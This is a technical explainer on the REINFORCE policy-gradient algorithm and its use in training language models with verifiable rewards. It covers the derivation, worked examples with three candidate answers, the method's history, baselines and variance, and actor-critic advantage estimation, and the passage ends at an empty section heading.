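# The REINFORCE policy-gradient algorithm, from 1992 to training language models with verifiable rewards

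## Training a language model on answers a program can check

REINFORCE is an algorithm for improving a system that makes random choices, using only a single number that rates each result. Ronald Williams of Northeastern University set it out for neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Developers now use variants of it to train language models to solve mathematical problems, write software and prove theorems. The model produces an answer, a program checks it, and training makes correct answers more likely. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of one's own trials rather than from examples someone else has prepared.

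Kyars's online reference book *What is RLVR?* lists mathematics, code, proofs, tools and agent environments (settings where a model acts over many steps) as sources of verifiable rewards. Much of what follows draws on openly documented work, because the largest companies publish little. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes signs that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have made further advances, but the details remain proprietary.

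### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end. The model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine the probabilities.

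Seen as a source of random choices, the model is a *policy*. One complete answer that it samples for one question, or *prompt*, is a *rollout*, and a rollout includes whatever reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens, the probability of the whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before it:

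$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the policy and $\theta$ for its weights.

The weights get most of their content from pretraining. The training software runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and at each position adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. This produces a *base model*, which continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. *Supervised fine-tuning* corrects this by applying the same next-token objective to prepared pairs of prompts and good answers, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. After fine-tuning,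 the model replies that the capital is Paris.

Both stages train the model to imitate text, which leaves two problems. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described them for translation, summarization and image captioning. First, during training the model predicts each word from correct preceding text, but in use it must continue from its own words. An early mistake therefore puts it in situations it never trained on, and errors accumulate. Second, training scores individual words, while users care about the whole output. This is clear in arithmetic, where a long calculation with one wrong digit near the end matches the example answer at almost every token but is still wrong.

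### A verdict without a derivative

Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as an example. The prompt can include an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box. A few lines of code then extract the number from the box and compare it with 77, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The returned number is the *reward*, and the program that assigns it is the *verifier*. Suppose the model lists the primes correctly in some rollouts, includes 1 and reaches 78 in others, and omits 2 and reaches 75 in others. Both wrong answers receive 0, which doesn't indicate where the mistake is.

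Backpropagation, the method usually used to train neural networks, can't be applied directly to this verdict. It works backwards from one final number, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a tiny change in each weight would change that number. This works well for supervised fine-tuning, where the final number is the log-probability of a given token, which varies smoothly with the weights. For the verdict on a rollout, the chain rule fails at two of the steps between the weights and the verdict.

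Backpropagation can't carry a gradient from the reward back to the model's weights, for two reasons. The first is that the verifier scores finished text, and text can't change by a small amount from "78" toward "77", so the reward has no derivative with respect to the text. Often the verifier is also a separate piece of software that runs tests, which the training software can't differentiate. The second is that each token is drawn at random. Suppose that after "58 + 19 =" the model gives "77" a probability of 0.60. If a small change to a weight raises this to 0.601 and the random number stays the same, the software will nearly always draw the same token as before, and occasionally a different one. The derivative of the draw with respect to the weight is therefore zero wherever it exists. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017), a paper on estimating gradients in such cases, lists the same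 two obstacles: a reward function that is a black box to the learner, and discrete sampling, whose discontinuities leave the objective with zero gradient.

Williams had already found in 1992 that one can differentiate through some random draws. If part of a network outputs a number from a normal distribution, one can write that number as $\mu + \sigma z$, with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and standard random noise $z$, and differentiate the formula as usual. A unit that outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has no such formula. If the payoff is $J(1)$ or $J(0)$, its expected value is $pJ(1) + (1-p)J(0)$, and the derivative with respect to $p$ is $J(1) - J(0)$. Backpropagation would instead give the slope of $J$ at one of the two points, which may be unrelated to that difference. Choosing a token is a draw of this second kind, with ten thousand or more options instead of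 two.

The average verdict changes smoothly with the model's weights, unlike a single verdict. For the primes question, this average is the probability of a correct answer, which is the sum of the probabilities of all rollouts that end in 77. There are too many possible rollouts to compute this sum by enumeration. Ranzato and colleagues put typical vocabularies at about $10^4$ words and sentences at 10 to 30 words, so even 10-word sentences allow about $10^{40}$ possible sequences, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens.

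REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the average reward from a few sampled rollouts. It treats the reward as a constant and differentiates only the log-probability of the sampled tokens. The gradient of that log-probability, called the *score*, is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled tokens more likely. Williams proved that the average update built from rewards and scores never points toward lower average reward.

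### The training loop

In outline, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample several answers from the current model for each prompt in a batch.
2. Run the verifier on every answer to obtain its reward.
3. Compare each reward with a reference value, an estimate of what the model could be expected to achieve.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers above the reference become more probable and answers below it less probable.
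5. Repeat with the updated model.

The reference value is the *baseline*, and the reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. If the model has recently answered about half of such questions correctly, the baseline might be 0.5, so a rollout ending in 77 has an advantage of +0.5 and one ending in 78 has an advantage of −0.5. The update then makes the choices in the first rollout more likely and those in the second less likely. With a baseline of zero, wrong answers would contribute nothing to the update and would lose probability only because correct ones gained it. A running average of past rewards is one of the baselines Williams discussed. Current systems more often compute the baseline from the other rollouts sampled for the same prompt (together called a *group*) or use a *critic*, a second model trained to predict the reward from a partial answer.

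Williams described most of this loop in 1992. The units of his network produce random outputs and send them to an environment, and every unit receives the same single number as a reward. In his episodic version, the network runs for a fixed number of time steps and receives one reward at the end. A rollout closely fits this description, with tokens as the steps and the verdict as the final reward.

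This training also has a weakness that Williams reported in 1992. Episodic REINFORCE was especially slow in his experiments, which did not surprise him, since it spreads credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026), which proposes a finer division of credit, reports that the usual methods still do this. They give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a flawed step or a filler word in a correct solution is reinforced as much as a valid inference.

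The starting point, however, is new. Textbook reinforcement learning starts with a policy that acts at random, and a random policy over tokens would practically never write a readable sum, let alone put 77 in a box. Almost every reward would be 0, so the loop would have almost nothing to reinforce. Ranzato and colleagues faced this problem in 2015 and started from a network already trained to predict the next word. Pretraining now provides this starting point on a much larger scale.

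According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning passes over its examples once or twice, while RLVR may revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. This repetition is less wasteful than it may seem because the model generates new answers each time.

### Verifiers and learned preferences

Reinforcement learning was first applied to widely used language models with rewards based on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its rating then serves as the reward. For many requests there is little alternative. For example, some explanations of opportunity cost are clearer, more complete or more helpful than others, but no program can check them against a single right answer. But a reward model only approximates what people want,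 and training hard against it can produce text that it rates highly and people do not. A verifier replaces this learned approximation with a fixed rule. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests, answer matchers and theorem provers as typical examples, all deterministic, so the same answer always earns the same reward.

A task can be verifiable without having a single right answer. Many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, and one set of unit tests can check them all. According to Lambert, a member of the team that coined the term RLVR, this is why the team dropped its earlier name for the method, which referred to "ground truth" rewards. The check must take little enough compute to run on every rollout. Some checks are much more reliable than others. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs of the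 statement it receives, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which trains a model to answer open-domain questions with a search tool, describes its answer-matching signal as noisy.

### On-policy data, entropy and pass@k

Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from exactly the model being updated, and *off-policy* when they come from an older or numerically different one. The distinction matters because REINFORCE is meant to raise the average reward over the current model's own samples. A single update changes the model's probabilities, so the existing rollouts become samples from a slightly different policy. Lambert notes that writers on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, for any text from the same edition of a model.

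*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's choices are. For one token position with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which comes to 1 bit for two equally likely tokens and about 0.08 bits when one of the two has probability 0.99. A model with low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time. That is often welcome in a finished product, but it starves the loop, which learns from differences between good and bad rollouts and finds none when all of them agree.

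*Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ is. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, pass@k equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, so a success rate of 10% on one try becomes about 65% on ten. When the reward is 1 or 0, the average reward on a prompt is pass@1, so the training loop pushes up pass@1. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. On a test of two problems, for example, a model that solves each problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%, while a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% on both measures.

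### Chronology

Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers including Ranzato and colleagues tried it on language tasks such as translation and summarization. From 2019, reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant training on human preferences, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE. In 2024, several groups returned to simpler REINFORCE-style methods, and the open training recipe Tülu 3 introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous. By late 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had reported reinforcement learning on a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warned that the resources needed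 were rapidly making complete training of this kind less accessible.

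## The REINFORCE update: derivation and a worked example

The step of the training loop that changes the weights is a single multiplication. After a trial, Williams adds to each weight $w$ the amount

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial w}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The last factor is the component of the score for this weight. Williams called $r-b$ the offset reinforcement and the last factor the characteristic eligibility. The name REINFORCE abbreviates the formula in those terms: REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility.

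Backpropagation computes the score, and the reward enters as a plain number.

### From the average reward to the rule

Fix one prompt $x$ and let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$. The quantity to increase is the average reward over the model's own answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The weights affect only the probabilities in this sum, so differentiating gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

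This expression is correct but useless as it stands. It runs over every possible answer, and because its terms do not carry the weights $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, it is not an average that sampling could estimate. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ repairs this. By the chain rule, the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \ln \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

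The gradient is now an average over the model's own answers. Sampling an answer and multiplying its reward by its score gives an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that over many samples the estimates average to the true gradient.

The score method estimates every component of the gradient from one simulation. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, contrast this with the naive alternative of changing each parameter slightly in turn and rerunning the simulation. For a model with billions of weights, that would take billions of simulations per update.

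The division by the probability also has an intuitive explanation, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give in *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. The model samples high-probability answers most often, so those answers receive the most updates. Without the division, they could end up the most probable just because they were sampled often, even if other answers earned more reward.

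The derivation assumes that the sum can be differentiated term by term. This is always allowed when answer length is limited, because the number of possible answers is then finite. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a case where the assumption fails. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$ and the payoff is the number itself, the average payoff is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $+\tfrac12$, but the score formula gives $-\tfrac12$. The formula fails because $\theta$ determines which outcomes are possible. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so changing the weights never adds or removes an outcome.

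It remains to show that subtracting a baseline does no harm. The baseline contributes this much to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the weights are, so any change in the weights that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total. These changes still sum to zero when each is multiplied by the same baseline $b$, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update. This requires that $b$ not depend on which answer the model sampled, but it can depend on the prompt or even be random.

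Since the score averages to zero, the gradient is also the covariance between the reward and the score, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* points out. Williams described his algorithm similarly, as measuring how variations in the network's behaviour correlate with variations in its results.

### Three possible answers

Take the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20, and suppose that the model only ever gives three answers: 78 with probability 0.5, 75 with probability 0.3, and the correct 77 with probability 0.2. A language model obtains such probabilities from *logits*, one unrestricted number $z_i$ per option, through the softmax function:

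$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In this example the three logits play the part of the weights.

With only three answers, we can compute the true gradient directly. The average reward is $p_3$, the probability of 77. Its derivative with respect to the third logit is $p_3(1-p_3) = 0.16$, and its derivatives with respect to the first and second are $-p_3 p_1 = -0.10$ and $-p_3 p_2 = -0.06$. The true gradient is therefore $(-0.10, -0.06, +0.16)$.

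REINFORCE has to estimate this from samples. Under a softmax, the score is a list with 1 in the position of the sampled answer and 0 elsewhere, minus the list of the model's probabilities. The table gives the update for each answer the model might sample, leaving out the learning rate.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Score | Update with baseline 0 | Update with baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
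| 78 (wrong) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04) |
| 75 (wrong) | 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.10, −0.14, 0.04) |
| 77 (correct) | 0.2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−0.50, −0.30, 0.80) | (−0.40, −0.24, 0.64) |
| Average | | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16) | (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16) |

Both columns of updates average to the true gradient, although no single update equals it. With a baseline of 0, four samples in five produce no update and the fifth produces a large one. With a baseline of 0.2, the average reward, every sample produces an update.

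The variance measures how far single updates scatter around their average. On the third logit, without a baseline, it is

$$0.2 \times 0.80^2 - 0.16^2 = 0.1024$$

and with the baseline it is

$$0.8 \times 0.04^2 + 0.2 \times 0.64^2 - 0.16^2 = 0.0576$$

Averaging over $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so without the baseline we would need about 1.8 times as many samples for the same precision. Even with the baseline, a single update has a standard deviation of 0.24, larger than the 0.16 it estimates.

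The baseline lowers the total variance over the three logits from 0.157 to 0.103, although it slightly raises the variance on the second, from 0.0144 to 0.0156. Williams noted that the baseline that minimizes variance is not the average reward but a different quantity that is harder to estimate, and that Peter Dayan had found only a slight improvement in speed from using it in simulations. The gain is also small in this example, where the best single baseline, about 0.32, lowers the total variance by a further 8%.

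An update with a negative advantage can raise the probability of other wrong answers. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.2, one update after sampling 78 lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.46. The lost probability is split between the correct answer, 77, which rises from 0.20 to 0.21, and the equally wrong 75, which rises from 0.30 to 0.33. Sampling 77 is much more informative and doubles its probability to 0.40.

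### The two theorems

Williams stated his result for networks in which each weight may have its own learning rate and baseline. He required the learning rate to be nonnegative and to depend only on the unit's weights and on time. The baseline must be independent of the unit's output, given the network's weights and the unit's input. He also assumed that the environment draws inputs and rewards from fixed distributions and that the output probabilities are differentiable.

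Under these conditions, by Theorem 1, the inner product of the average update and the gradient of the average reward is never negative, so the average update never points downhill. If all learning rates are positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If they all equal $\alpha$, the average update is $\alpha$ times the gradient.

The proof needs little beyond the derivation above. Each weight's average change is its own learning rate times its own component of the gradient, so the inner product is

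$$\sum_i \alpha_i \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

Kaelbling (1996) explains in *REINFORCE Algorithms* that, with unequal learning rates, the average update stays in the same half-space as the gradient but need not follow the steepest direction.

Current training methods can violate both conditions. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, scales each weight's step partly by the size of the current gradient, which depends on the sampled answers, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The second condition fails when developers compute an answer's baseline from the rewards of a group that includes that answer.

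The theorem is also only about averages. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, gives essentially the same estimator and likewise cautions that it is unbiased over batches that the current policy collects, but the estimate from any one finite batch can differ from the true gradient.

Theorem 1 covers a single input, a single output and an immediate reward. *Episodic* REINFORCE, with its $k$ time steps and one reward at the end, adds up the scores of all the steps and multiplies the sum by the one advantage:

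$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b) \sum_{t=1}^{k} \frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\partial w}$$

where $x_t$ is the network's input at step $t$ and $y_t$ its output. Theorem 2 extends all the conclusions of Theorem 1 to this rule. The baseline must now be independent of every output in the episode, and the learning rate may change from one episode to the next but not in response to what happens within one.

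Williams proved it by "unfolding" the network in time into $k$ copies, one per time step, each passing its results to the next. This larger network has no loops and receives one reward, so Theorem 1 applies to it. The copies share the same weights, and by the chain rule the derivative for a shared weight is the sum of the derivatives for its copies, which gives the sum in the formula.

### From episodes to answers

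The table matches the episodic rule to a language model item by item.

| Episodic REINFORCE | Language model |
|---|---|
| Network with fixed weights during an episode | Model with fixed weights while it writes an answer |
| Input at step $t$ | Prompt and all tokens so far |
| Random output at step $t$ | Next token |
| Episode of $k$ steps | Complete answer |
| Sum of the scores of all steps | Gradient of the log-probability of the whole answer |
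| Single reward at the end | Verdict of the verifier |
| Baseline | Expected success on the prompt |

The fifth row holds because the probability of a rollout is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, so the score of the rollout is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

Williams fixed the number of steps in advance, but answers vary in length. We can treat a short answer as if it continued to the maximum length with forced blank tokens. Those tokens have probability 1 whatever the weights are, so their scores are zero and they add nothing to the update. Baxter and Bartlett also describe REINFORCE directly for episodes of random length, which run from a start state to a goal state.

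The other detail is that a language model is random only at its output. It computes its probabilities deterministically and then makes one random draw per token, whereas in most of Williams's networks every unit produced a random output. Williams also covered networks with "deterministic hidden units" and random output units. For these, one takes the derivative of the log-probability at the output and runs an ordinary backward pass to get the score for every weight. Training software does the same today. For each sampled token, the derivative at the logits is, as in the example, a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, minus the vector of probabilities. The software multiplies this derivative by the advantage before propagating it back.

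### Fine-tuning on one's own correct answers

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline. Sample $N$ answers, of which $M$ are correct. Wrong answers contribute nothing, and the REINFORCE update is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{\text{correct } y} \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning on those same $M$ correct answers would take the step

$$\frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{\text{correct } y} \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

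The direction is the same, and the length differs by the factor $M/N$, the fraction of answers that were correct. Plain REINFORCE on a verifiable task is therefore supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, keeping only those the verifier marks correct. In the three-answer example, fine-tuning on 77 gives a gradient of $(-0.5, -0.3, 0.8)$ with respect to the logits, five times the true gradient, because one answer in five is correct.

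The factor matters when a batch contains several prompts. REINFORCE gives each prompt a total weight in proportion to how often the model already solves it. If a developer instead keeps one correct answer for every prompt, easy and hard prompts count equally. Training then follows, on average, the gradient of $\ln J$ rather than $J$ for each prompt, since $\nabla J / J = \nabla \ln J$. This gives prompts that the model rarely solves more relative weight than they have under REINFORCE.

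The equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning holds for only one update at a time. Each update changes the model, so REINFORCE requires new answers from the new model. A developer who keeps training on the old answers is imitating an earlier version of the model, which is a different procedure unless it corrects for stale samples. Adding a baseline also ends the equivalence. The update becomes a *weighted* form of fine-tuning in which wrong answers have negative weights, so the model learns to avoid them as well as to repeat correct ones.

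With or without a baseline, every example comes from the model, so a problem that it never solves supplies no correct answer to imitate.

### Older versions of the idea

The oldest relative of REINFORCE comes from psychology. *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) surveys simple machines that choose randomly among a few actions and adjust the probabilities according to the response. It compares such a machine to a student answering a multiple-choice question from a teacher whose verdicts are sometimes wrong. One of the rules, *linear reward-inaction*, raises the probability of a rewarded action by a fixed fraction of its distance to 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged after a failure. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller were the first to consider this rule, as a model of animal and human learning, and Shapiro and Narendra later arrived at it independently in engineering.

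Williams showed that for two actions this is REINFORCE. Let a unit output $y = 1$ with probability $p$ and $y = 0$ otherwise. The score with respect to $p$ is $(y-p)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. With no baseline and a learning rate of $\rho\, p(1-p)$ the denominator cancels, leaving

$$\Delta p = \rho\, r\,(y - p)$$

which for rewards of 1 and 0 is the linear reward-inaction rule. Its indifference to failures is the same property that makes plain REINFORCE resemble fine-tuning on correct answers. Narendra and Thathachar found it surprisingly useful: a version that also penalizes failures is only certain to do better than choosing at random, while the version that ignores them can come as close to the best action as one likes.

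Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson brought such rules into neural networks in the early 1980s. Their 1983 paper, according to Baxter and Bartlett, already contained a thresholded version of the policy-gradient method for neuron-like elements. It also paired the part that acts with one that predicts reward, the ancestor of today's critics. The running-average baseline comes from Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, where he called it reinforcement comparison. Williams reports that in Sutton's tests on single units, the algorithm that turned out to be REINFORCE with this baseline beat all the others.

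The gradient formula was used in operations research before this neural-network work. Kleijnen and Rubinstein (1996), in *Optimization and Sensitivity Analysis of Computer Simulation Models by the Score Function*, trace it to four independent publications between 1967 and 1969, including one by Rubinstein and one by Miller on the design of stable nuclear reactors. The purpose was to learn from a simulation how a system's performance would respond to a change in its settings. Glynn (1990), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, uses the example of a computer that sends each job to one of two storage devices of different speeds. The designer wants to know what fraction of jobs should go to each device, and the average time a job spends in the system is hard to calculate but easy to simulate. The fraction corresponds to the model's weights, and the average time corresponds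 to the reward.

Several groups worked on the formula in 1986. Glynn (1986), in *Stochastic Approximation for Monte Carlo Optimization*, used it to optimize step by step, which is already close to a training loop. Reiman and Weiss found it independently that year, and Rubinstein (1986), in *The score function approach for sensitivity analysis of computer simulation models*, extended his own earlier work. Williams's first technical report also dates from 1986. Baxter and Bartlett regard his derivation as independent of the operations researchers' work, and his 1992 paper cites none of them.

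The estimator was about 25 years old when REINFORCE appeared. Williams contributed its form for neural networks. He showed that it works for units with almost any kind of random output, and that broadcasting a single number to all the units is enough to train them. Language models depend most on his third result, that the estimator can be combined with backpropagation, which simulation researchers had no reason to consider.

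### Williams's own verdicts

Williams tested REINFORCE on multilayer and recurrent networks in preliminary experiments and wrote that it is "generally very slow even when it succeeds". The tasks had known correct outputs, but the networks received only a reward. He often had to choose the reward function carefully, because some of the obvious choices had severe false maxima, settings that looked best locally but were poor solutions.

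REINFORCE is slow partly because the model gets only one number per answer, whereas a worked solution would correct it at every token. The noise in the example makes this worse, and it grows as success becomes rarer. If the probability of 77 were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the model would need about a thousand samples to produce one success. The networks of the time also slowed learning. When every unit is random, the algorithm has to estimate each unit's effect on the reward through the noise of all the others, without using the known connections between them. Language models avoid this second problem because backpropagation handles everything except the choice of tokens.

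The episodic form was slower still because it spreads credit evenly across the episode. An extension of the example shows why this matters. Before answering, the model now opens with "So" or "Thus", each with probability 0.5, and the opening has no effect on the answer. When the model writes "So" and then 77, the update with a baseline of 0.2 raises the logit of "So" by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, as if the word had helped. Over many rollouts these changes cancel, because "So" and "Thus" are equally likely to precede a correct answer. In any one rollout they are noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

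Longer answers make the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one weight controls 1,000 such irrelevant choices as well as the final answer. Their contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $1{,}000 \times 0.04 = 40$, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.3 around a true gradient of 0.16. Reducing the standard deviation to the size of the true gradient would require averaging over more than 1,500 rollouts. *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation* (Glynn, 1987) had already found that the variance grows linearly with the number of steps when estimating long-run costs in simulations, and exponentially when the samples come from a system with different parameters.

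Williams knew of a partial remedy for tasks that give rewards along the way. A choice can't affect earlier rewards, so its credit can exclude them. This changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, because every token comes before it.

Williams named the lack of a general convergence theory as a main disadvantage. Theorems 1 and 2 describe the average direction of the next step from a given set of weights, but not where a long sequence of random steps ends up, or whether it converges at all. Simulations suggested that REINFORCE usually reaches a *local* optimum, a point that no small change improves. Later theory supports this under certain conditions. According to Sutton and Barto's chapter, REINFORCE converges to a local optimum if the learning rate shrinks over time in the standard way. Baxter and Bartlett give the usual requirement, which is that the learning rates add up to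 infinity, so that the weights can travel any distance, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. These results don't guarantee that a training run of limited length will reach a local optimum.

His last reservation was that the algorithm can settle on a worse action even though its average movement is always toward the better one. For example, a unit might use the linear reward-inaction rule with $\rho = 0.2$ to choose between two actions, starting at even odds, where the better action earns 1 and the worse earns 0.5. Each time the unit picks the worse action, the reward is still positive, so the probability of the better one shrinks by a tenth and the unit becomes more likely to pick the worse one again. The chance that it never tries the better action is about 0.3%, and the total chance of ending at the wrong one is higher because an unlucky run can also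 begin later. Once the probability has reached 0 or 1, the unit stops exploring and can no longer learn.

Researchers at first reported that linear reward-inaction always finds the best action, as Narendra and Thathachar recount, and only later found the exception. A smaller step makes the failure rarer, and Kaelbling (1996), in *Learning Automata*, notes that a small enough step makes it as improbable as one likes, though learning then takes longer. A baseline between the two rewards, say 0.75, addresses the cause, because picking the worse action then gives a negative advantage and both outcomes move the unit toward the better action. Williams conjectured that REINFORCE in general behaves similarly, with a chance of getting stuck that is typically small and depends on the baseline.

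A verifier that gives wrong answers a reward of exactly 0 removes this trap even without a baseline, because sampling a wrong answer then leaves the weights unchanged. The trap returns if the verifier sometimes passes wrong answers. A milder version remains even with a perfect verifier. When two answers are both correct, linear reward-inaction drifts at random between them until only one is left. In 1991, Williams and Jing Peng had already tried to counter this by adding an entropy term to the reward to encourage the network to keep its choices varied, and they found that it helped some networks perform especially well.

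## Choosing between plain REINFORCE and a learned critic

Because REINFORCE credits every token of an answer equally, its gradient estimates are noisy for long answers. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers developed a series of remedies, ending with PPO. The first teams to train language models on human preferences adopted PPO in full, but from 2024 many trainers removed most of its parts.

### A separate advantage for each token

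In the earlier example, the model's chance of reaching 77 is 0.2 both before and after it opens with "So". If each token's advantage measured how much it changed the chance of success, "So" would get 0 and a final "77" would get 0.8. The 1,000 irrelevant choices that dominated the gradient would add nothing to it.

The *policy gradient theorem* shows that such advantages give the correct gradient. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and all tokens before position $t$. The *value* $V(s_t)$ is the model's chance of success if it continues from there, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is its chance once it has added the token $y_t$. Then

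$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

This follows from REINFORCE in two steps. First, once the text so far and the next token are fixed, the token's score is fixed too, so we can replace the reward with its average over all possible continuations, which is $Q$. Second, we can subtract $V$ without biasing the gradient because $V$ depends only on earlier text. Williams required a baseline independent of every output in the episode, but a token's baseline may depend on the tokens before it. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so $Q(s_t, y_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$, and the advantage is the difference between two successive values.

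Nobody knows these values exactly. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, wrote the gradient in a form that an approximate $Q$ or advantage can help to estimate. They also gave the first proof that a method that alternates between estimating values and improving the policy converges to a locally optimal policy with any differentiable approximation. Williams had lacked this kind of guarantee for REINFORCE.

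### Errors in the critic

Methods that learn the values alongside the policy are called *actor-critic* methods. The policy is the actor, and the model that predicts the values is the critic. In preference training, the critic is often a *value head*, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A value head is an output layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities, usually on top of a second copy of the language model. Training moves the critic's prediction at every position in an answer toward that answer's final reward, which is 0 or 1. Over many answers, the best prediction at each position is the chance of success from there.

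A critic that is wrong introduces *bias*, an error that more samples do not remove. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, considered bias more harmful than variance, since it can lead training to a solution that is not even a local optimum. Their *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) has a setting, $\lambda$, for how far to trust the critic. With a single reward at the end and no discounting of later rewards, it is

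$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad \delta_T = r - V(s_T)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction across that token. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $r - V(s_t)$, as in REINFORCE with a baseline that varies from token to token.

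We can treat the primes problem as two choices, a list of primes and a final number. In this example, the true chance of success is 0.2 at the start and 0.6 after a correct list, and the model then correctly answers 77. With exact values, $\lambda = 0$ gives both choices an advantage of 0.4, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the list 0.8 and the number 0.4. If the critic instead wrongly predicts 0.1 after a correct list, $\lambda = 0$ gives the list $-0.1$, so training discourages a correct step every time it occurs. With $\lambda = 1$, the list still gets 0.8 and the number gets 0.9. The faulty prediction then serves only as a poor baseline for the number, which adds noise but leaves the average update correct.

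### Limits on the size of each step

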